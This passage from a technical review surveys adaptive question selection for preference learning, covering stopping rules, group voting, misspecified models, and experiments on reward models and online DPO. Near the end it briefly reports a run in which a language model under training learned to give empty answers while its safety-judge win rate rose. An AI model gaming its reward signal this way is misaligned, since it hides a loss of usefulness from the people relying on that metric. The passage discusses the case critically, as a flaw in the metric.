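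The procedure, called ALEC, starts with enough comparisons to connect all the alternatives. After each answer, it recalculates the ranking and compares the leader with the highest-ranked alternative the leader has not yet faced. It also calculates the probability that each challenger is better than the leader by more than the tolerance. ALEC stops when these probabilities add up to at most 10%, or when it has asked two additional questions per alternative.

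Because these probabilities are Bayesian, they remain valid when questions are chosen adaptively, so the rule doesn't need to repeat questions as the main algorithm of Zhao and Jun does. The probabilities do depend on the assumed prior and noise. With a tolerance of 5%, the rule saved 11–36% of the additional questions in simulations with 11 or 15 alternatives. The loss exceeded 5% in at most 9.5% of the runs it stopped early. With a more optimistic assumption about noise, that figure rose to about 17% in the noisiest simulations.

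The results also show why finding the exact winner can be too strict a goal. With 15 alternatives and moderate noise, the best one was identified in only 76% of runs, even after all 105 comparisons. The stopping procedure used an average of about 39 comparisons and chose an alternative that scored, on average, only 1.7% below the best.

In the same setting, after 15 additional questions, ALEC found the best alternative in 68% of runs, compared with 61% for both A-optimal and random questions. A-optimal questions did well at estimating the whole ranking, which is a different goal from finding the best alternative. A variant of ALEC that uses the sizes of the margins and their variances, and is therefore closer to MPC, reached 70%. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek have not yet tested the procedure with real users, who may tire or answer less consistently than the simulation assumes.

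### One member's near tie in a group decision

The group version of MPC targets the pair of alternatives whose order is least certain for any member, but the voting rules of Zhao and colleagues combine the members' preferences into a chance of winning for each alternative. Under their version of plurality voting, this chance is the average of the members' probabilities of ranking that alternative first, and the least certain pair may have almost no effect on it.

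Suppose a panel of five is choosing among X, Y and Z, and one member prefers X to each of the others by a margin of 3 but is nearly indifferent between Y and Z. If this member turned out to prefer Y to Z by 0.2 instead of valuing them equally, with Z's utility unchanged, Y's chance of winning the panel's vote would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points. MPC could still use most of the budget on comparing Y and Z.

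One member's near tie can matter to the group. Suppose five members choose between X and Y by majority vote. Two prefer X by 3 units of utility, two prefer Y by 0.5, and the fifth prefers Y by 0.02. The fifth member's slight preference decides the vote, and choosing Y instead of X lowers the group's total utility by about 5. A tolerance applied to each member separately would wrongly dismiss the fifth member's comparison as unimportant.

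If the group instead chooses the alternative with the highest total utility, the fifth member's preference hardly matters. A suitable measure of certainty is then

|sum of the members' estimated margins| / standard deviation of that sum.

Maximizing total utility requires the members' utilities to be on a common scale, which voting does not. Zilberstein and colleagues take this approach to heart transplants. They asked each participant about 40 questions comparing the overall results of hypothetical allocation policies, such as deaths on the waiting list and survival after transplantation. They then combined the individual weights and searched for the best policy. By the combined measure, current US policy achieves 66% of what would have been possible with hindsight, and the policy they found achieves 95%.

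Zhao and colleagues leave better criteria for group decisions to future work and mention earlier research that applies minimax regret to voting. In general, a system should score each question by how much the answer could change the result under the group's decision rule.

### High certainty from a wrong model

All of these criteria rely on the preference model. If the model is wrong, more answers can make the system more certain of a wrong order. Suppose three hotels have 100, 200 and 300 rooms. Their true utilities are 0, 1 and 0.5 because guests prefer a medium-sized hotel. The system assumes that utility rises or falls steadily with size, so it gives size a single weight.

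Under this model, comparing the smallest hotel with the largest gives the most information, and MPC, D-optimality and E-optimality all choose that comparison every time. Guests prefer the largest to the smallest by 0.5, so the system infers that each additional 100 rooms adds 0.25. The medium hotel is actually better than the largest by 0.5, but after 400 answers the system ranks the largest above it by about 4.8 standard deviations, which under the model means a chance of error of less than one in a million.

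Directly comparing the medium and largest hotels would probably reveal the mistake. In 50 such comparisons, the model predicts that guests will choose the medium hotel about 22 times, while the true utilities imply about 31. But the system is unlikely to ask for this comparison, because the order is already certain under its model. Reserving just a few questions for pairs with high certainty is a way to check the model.

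Similar errors can arise with gambles. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) gives an example of a person whose choices follow cumulative prospect theory, in which people treat gains and losses differently and distort probabilities. If an analyst assumes standard expected utility instead, the person's answers can lead the analyst to rule out their true preferences. A worst-case guarantee over the remaining preferences then does not cover that person.

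A wrong assumption about noise can remove the benefit of choosing questions adaptively. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) uses simulations to compare two kinds of inconsistent answers. When the simulated people had fixed weights but made errors in answering, a Bayesian adaptive method did better than random questions. When the weights themselves varied from one answer to the next, it usually did no better. This is probably because varying weights add more noise to comparisons with large attribute differences, which the usual formula treats as especially informative.

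A person may want an automated rule to avoid harming one group disproportionately, but whether a single decision is disproportionate depends on all the others. Flanigan and Si prove that pairwise comparisons of individual cases cannot reveal the strongest preferences of this kind, so no choice of such questions would reveal them. Asking people to compare the overall results of different policies, as Zilberstein and colleagues do, can cover these concerns if the listed results measure them.

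Removing the model's assumptions is also impractical. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if utility can be any function that never falls when an attribute improves, finding the best outcome for even two people can require information that grows exponentially with the number of attributes. They therefore use a weighted sum. None of the language models they tested against it predicted participants' choices more accurately, even when given the participants' answers and written explanations.

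## What the experiments found

Most comparisons so far rely on calculations that assume the preference model is right. Five studies published between 2013 and 2026 tested selection rules by experiment, each with random selection as a baseline. The studies measured quite different outcomes, and a criterion can do well on the quantity it is designed to optimize but badly on a different measure.

### Simulated people and sushi

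Azari Soufiani and colleagues compared random selection with D-optimality, E-optimality and their new criterion, the original form of MPC. Each simulation had 100 people, and the system chose whom to ask next for a full ranking. After 100 rankings every method has the same data, so one method can beat another only before then.

The experiments measured accuracy by Kendall correlation, the share of pairs that the estimated ranking puts in the same order as the true ranking minus the share it puts in the opposite order. Some tests scored the group's ranking, which depends only on the intrinsic utilities that everyone shares. Others scored each individual's predicted ranking.

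The simulation had two versions. In the first, shared tastes were weak, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for the intrinsic utilities and 1 for the random error in each person's utilities. In the second, the intrinsic utilities had a standard deviation of 1 and the error was half as large. A third test used real people's sushi preferences. Nobody knows the true ranking of sushi, so the researchers fitted their model to the rankings of 1,000 people and treated the fitted parameters as the truth.

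| Data | Ranking scored | Order of the methods, best first | Examples of differences significant at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak shared tastes | Group | No clear order | None |
| Weak shared tastes | Individuals | New criterion, then E and random about level, then D (below 50 rankings) | E over D at 24–25 rankings |
| Strong shared tastes | Group | E, new criterion, random, D | E and new criterion over random at 34–44 rankings |
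| Strong shared tastes | Individuals | E, new criterion, random, D | E over D at 29–42 rankings |
| Sushi | Group | All low | None reported |
| Sushi | Individuals | New criterion, then E and D close to random | None |

E-optimality outperformed the new criterion in both tests with strong shared tastes, even though only the new criterion was designed for rankings. In the group test, this lead was not significant in the range where both methods beat random selection. The tests with strong shared tastes changed both the size of the shared differences and the amount of noise, so the results do not show which change helped E-optimality.

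The paper concludes that the new criterion can significantly improve on random selection. The main evidence is the range from 34 to 44 rankings in one of the six tests. At a 90% confidence level, about one comparison in ten between equally good methods comes out significant by chance, and this study compared methods at up to 100 sample sizes. Neighbouring sample sizes share most of their data, so a chance lead can last for several of them. The results are therefore suggestive, but they don't establish a ranking of the criteria.

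D-optimality did worse than random selection in three of the four simulated tests. For the group ranking, this is plausibly because the determinant covers all the parameters, including the weights that link personal attributes to those of the alternatives, even though the group ranking does not depend on those weights. With three attributes on each side, there would be nine such weights, as many as the free intrinsic utilities of ten alternatives. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because D-optimality also did worse on individual rankings, which depend on all the parameters.

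### Group decisions on a budget of 90 cents

Zhao and colleagues simulated a hiring decision with five panel members, 20 other employees and ten candidates. Each person and candidate had three attributes. The system could ask an employee to compare two candidates, choose the best of ten or rank all ten. It started with the answers to 50 random comparisons and then had $0.90 to spend on more questions, at the prices from the timing study.

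The score was half the sum of the absolute errors in the candidates' estimated chances of winning the panel's vote, a measure called the total variation distance. If the true chances are 50%, 30% and 20% and the estimates are 45%, 35% and 20%, the distance is 0.05.

Over 400 trials, D-optimality, E-optimality and MPC did about equally well, and all three beat random selection. At $0.85, MPC had 15% less error than random selection. To reach a distance of 0.064, MPC needed 20% less money than random selection when the panel voted by plurality, and 23.5% less under the Borda rule, which gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it.

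The three criteria could not differ much under this design. A full ranking of ten candidates costs about $0.047, so the budget covers 19 rankings, and there were only 20 employees to ask. D-optimality almost always selected full rankings, so it usually collected rankings from nearly every employee. MPC and E-optimality selected a more varied mix of questions, but MPC also tended to select full rankings early on.

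The simulated preferences were also mild. The nine weights were positive and summed to 1, which gives the margin between two candidates a standard deviation of about 0.6. At that margin, an employee picks the better candidate with probability p of about 65%, so p(1−p) is 0.23, close to its maximum of 0.25. Few pairs were lopsided, so the experiments offered little test of criteria that differ in how they treat such pairs.

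The advantage over random selection may come mostly from the type of question chosen. The possible questions were 900 pairwise comparisons of candidates, 20 "best of ten" questions and 20 full rankings. If random selection was equally likely to pick any of the 940, about 96% of its questions were pairwise comparisons, which provide much less information than full rankings for each cent spent.

A rough calculation with the information figures from the timing study shows that, at $0.85, asking only for full rankings would give standard errors about 30% lower than drawing evenly from the 940 questions, and about 15% lower than drawing evenly from the three types. A fairer baseline would ask randomly chosen employees for full rankings. Without that comparison, the experiment supports asking for full rankings but provides little evidence that the choice of employee matters.

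### Average scores and fully correct rankings

Neither study counted how often the whole ranking was right, although getting the whole ranking right is the goal that best justifies MPC. The Kendall correlation changes little when the last error is corrected. With ten alternatives there are 45 pairs, so a ranking with one reversed pair scores 0.956 and a perfect one scores 1.

Suppose one method gets the whole ranking right 30% of the time and another 60% of the time, and both reverse a single pair otherwise. Their average correlations are 0.969 and 0.982. The second method produces a correct ranking twice as often, but a study would need many runs to detect the 0.013 difference in average correlation.

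The winner distribution is even further from MPC's target. As the example of the panel member with a near tie showed, one member's least certain pair can have almost no effect on the vote. Zhao and colleagues did not test the versions of MPC for finding one person's best k alternatives, which might have been easier to evaluate because a study could count how often they found the right set.

These two experiments therefore leave the theoretical case for MPC largely untested. E-optimality's lead in 2013 does not contradict that case, because a criterion that reduces the largest uncertainty across the whole model may well get more pairs right on average while leaving the closest pair unresolved.

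### D-optimality for reward models

Shen and colleagues tested eight ways of choosing which chatbot answers to compare:

- random selection
- D-optimality for the new batch alone
- D-optimality including earlier answers
- the determinant without p(1−p)
- the pairs whose predicted result is closest to 50–50, known as entropy sampling
- the pairs with the largest estimated margin
- a "coreset" method, which looks for a small sample that would produce nearly the same model as all the data
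- a version of BALD for batches

The training data contained 40,000 prompts from two collections about helpful and harmless behaviour, with ten answers to each prompt. Three language models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, provided the answers. In each round, the system received 20,000 candidate pairs and chose between 125 and 1,000 of them. Existing "golden" reward models labelled the chosen pairs in place of human annotators.

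The researchers evaluated each trained reward model on 2,000 new prompts with 500 answers each. One metric was how closely the model's ranking of the 500 answers agreed with the golden ranking, measured by Spearman correlation. The other was the golden score of the answer the model ranked first.

Both versions of D-optimality did better than the other methods on both scores, and their results varied less from run to run. This held for all three language models and both data sets, over five runs with different random seeds. The ranking of the methods changed little with a larger pool of prompts or a wider network. D-optimality did well even though neither score measures the determinant, which is what it optimises. The study did not include E-optimality or MPC.

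Two of the eight methods maximise the determinant for the new batch and differ only in whether they include the factor p(1−p). The one that includes it did better, so estimating how predictable each answer will be was worthwhile here, unlike in the experiments of Mukherjee and colleagues.

In a second set of experiments, a pair could combine answers to two different prompts. This usually helped every method, and entropy sampling improved the most. A likely reason is that two answers to the same prompt with nearly equal scores are often similar in content, so their difference vector is short. Answers to different prompts can have equal scores but very different attributes, which makes the comparison informative.

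A golden reward model can easily compare answers to different prompts because it scores every answer on one scale. People may find it much harder to judge whether a good recipe is better than good legal advice. Shen and colleagues note that such comparisons make sense only if answers to different prompts share a common scale. The golden labels also leave out disagreement between annotators, so the experiments show how quickly one reward model can learn to imitate another.

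### Adding the position of the interval

In *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment* and a later version of that paper, Zhao and Jun (2026) used three kinds of test to compare their methods with five others: random selection, D-optimality, the widest-interval rule of Das and colleagues, choosing the pair with the smallest estimated margin, and a method that goes through the pairs in random order and takes the first one that is still uncertain.

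One experiment measured held-out accuracy using human labels from the helpful and harmless data. Each method selected pairs in batches, and a reward model trained on those pairs then predicted which answer people had preferred in pairs it had not seen. Over 50 random splits of the data, Zhao and Jun's greedy rule consistently produced more accurate reward models than the other five methods.

D-optimality did well early and then improved slowly, while choosing the smallest margin started slowly and nearly caught up. The greedy score combines elements of both by subtracting the size of the margin from the half-width of the interval. On Nectar, another data set in the first version of the paper, the greedy rule had a clear early lead, but choosing the smallest margin did about as well later.

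D-optimality may slow down because it keeps selecting pairs whose order is already clear. Zhao and Jun say it slows down because it doesn't use the labels, but their formula for D-optimality includes p(1−p) at the current estimate, which depends on the labels.

The data set contains one fixed label for each pair, so asking about a pair again would add no information. This limits how many queries any rule can use on a single near tie. The experiment therefore tests whether close pairs are useful for training, but not whether a system can determine their order by asking repeatedly.

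*Best of eight.* For this test, a language model wrote eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, and each trained reward model chose one. Two larger reward models then served as judges and scored the chosen answers. The measure was

relative improvement = (score with the greedy rule − score with the other method) / (score with the other method − score of a random answer).

The relative improvements are hard to interpret without the underlying scores. Suppose a random answer scores 10 on average, the answer chosen after D-optimal training scores 12, and the one chosen after greedy training scores 12.1. The gain over a random answer rises from 2 to 2.1, a relative improvement of 5%. If the two chosen answers scored 10.2 and 10.3 instead, the same difference of 0.1 would be a 50% improvement.

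The greedy rule did better than all five other methods, for both judges and at three labelling budgets. The gain over D-optimality was among the smaller ones, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. One would expect a small gain because the score depends only on which answer comes first, while the greedy rule also asks about the order of the others.

The last test comes closer to the goal of MPC than any other in the five studies. It used a practical version of the round-based algorithm, instead of the greedy rule, on 100 simulated pairs with 15 attributes. Sixty pairs were easy, with margins between about 0.6 and 1, and 40 were hard, with margins between about 0.045 and 0.09. The difference vectors of the hard pairs all lay along the same combination of attributes, except for a component along the true weights.

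The experiments scored each algorithm by the share of pairs whose estimated margin exceeded a multiple of its standard deviation. For a 5% chance of error, the formula requires a multiple of about 4.3 after 20,000 labels. The algorithm with rounds scored highest after both 10,048 and 20,000 labels.

Always asking about the pair with the smallest margin did much worse than every other method, because it kept asking about the hard pairs and left many easy ones poorly measured. The hard pairs had difference vectors only 0.15 long, so at the same predictability, an answer about one of them adds about 1/44 as much information as an answer about an easy pair. The questions about hard pairs therefore yielded little information.

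This result supports combining the margin with its variance over using the margin alone. But the pool was built with a group of hard pairs that share attributes, which suits an algorithm that plans for them. It also allowed an average of 200 labels per pair, while the real data had one. The score counts the pairs that pass a threshold, so a method can score well without resolving the weakest pair.

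### Random selection in online training

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found little or no benefit from choosing questions actively in online direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a language model learns from preferences without a separate reward model. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge picks the better answer in selected pairs, and training makes the preferred answers more likely. The updated model then writes the next answers.

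The active rule first selects the prompts with the highest entropy, meaning those where the model gives its own answers the lowest probability on average. It then selects the pairs of answers to these prompts with the largest estimated margin, which is the difference between the two answers' estimated utilities. In DPO, an answer's estimated utility depends on how much more likely training has made that answer.

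They tested this rule with four language models of up to 7 billion parameters, on harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. The judges were three open reward models and three versions of GPT-5. The main score was the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the trained model's answer to that of the starting model. In the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, random selection had the higher average win rate 17 times. With GPT-5 judges it was ahead every time:

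| Task | Judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| Instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| Instructions | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Instructions | GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.4% | 49.1% |

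The active rule was also slow. Each cycle of selecting pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. When people supply the answers, the extra computing could still be worthwhile if it saved enough of their time, but in these experiments it usually saved none.

A high win rate did not always mean a better model. In one run scored with a safety reward model called Beaver, Gemma-2B's answers became shorter until all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet its win rate rose above 70%. For this reason, Oh and colleagues also measured the average change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

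On this second measure, active selection sometimes looked safer. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with Beaver as the judge, accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points with random selection and did not fall with active selection. Each method had only three runs, and the reported spread is consistent with one run losing about 28 points while the other two hardly changed. On instructions, with Llama-3.2-3B and a weak judge, accuracy instead fell by 9.4 points with active selection and rose by 1.1 with random selection. Three runs are too few to show that either method prevents such collapses.

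### Why the results differ

The rule that Oh and colleagues tested explains part of the apparent conflict. Its second stage prefers pairs with large estimated margins, whose answers are the easiest to predict, while MPC tends to do the opposite. Shen and colleagues also tested selection by the largest margin, and it did worse than D-optimality. The negative result from Oh and colleagues is therefore evidence against one rule, and they say that others, such as those that select for variety, might behave differently.

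The studies also trained different parts of the model. Zhao and Jun froze the language model's internal attributes and learned only the weights on them, to separate the effect of selection from the effect of changing the network. Shen and colleagues trained a small network on fixed numerical representations of the text. In both cases, an information matrix for the final layer describes most of what remains to be learned. In online DPO, each update changes the language model and the answers it will write next, so a pair that looked informative in one round may be less informative in the next.

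Any rule that uses variances also needs a good estimate of them. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared actively chosen questions with random ones for five ways of estimating a neural reward model's uncertainty. Active questions were significantly better with three of them, including an ensemble of separately trained networks. They were no better with dropout, which estimates uncertainty by switching off random parts of the network. With PreferenceEKF, the paper's own method, they matched random questions.

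The size and variety of the candidate pool matter too. Shen and colleagues selected between 0.6% and 5% of the available pairs in each round, so a good rule could avoid many poor questions, whereas the budget in the hiring simulation covered full rankings from 19 of the 20 employees. Oh and colleagues suggest that when a model writes its own candidate answers, nearly all the pairs are relevant to its training, so a random sample is already varied and useful. They also suggest that modern models have already learned most of what the task requires in pretraining, so a selection rule can add less. Their experiments fit both explanations but do not separate them, because none varied the pool or the amount of pretraining on its own.

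Noise affects the size of any advantage. The 2013 study found no clear order for the group ranking when the shared differences were a tenth as large as the random errors. At that noise level, most variation between runs comes from chance, so the benefit of a better choice of whom to ask is hard to detect with 100 rankings. The golden reward models of Shen and colleagues are at the other extreme because all their labels follow from one consistent set of scores.

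The answers in all five studies came from simulations, existing data sets or other models, not from people answering questions that a criterion had just chosen for them. Respondents who find every question hard may tire, guess or stop answering, and neither the studies nor the variance formulas account for this. The effect could matter most for MPC, which tends to give the same person one near tie after another.
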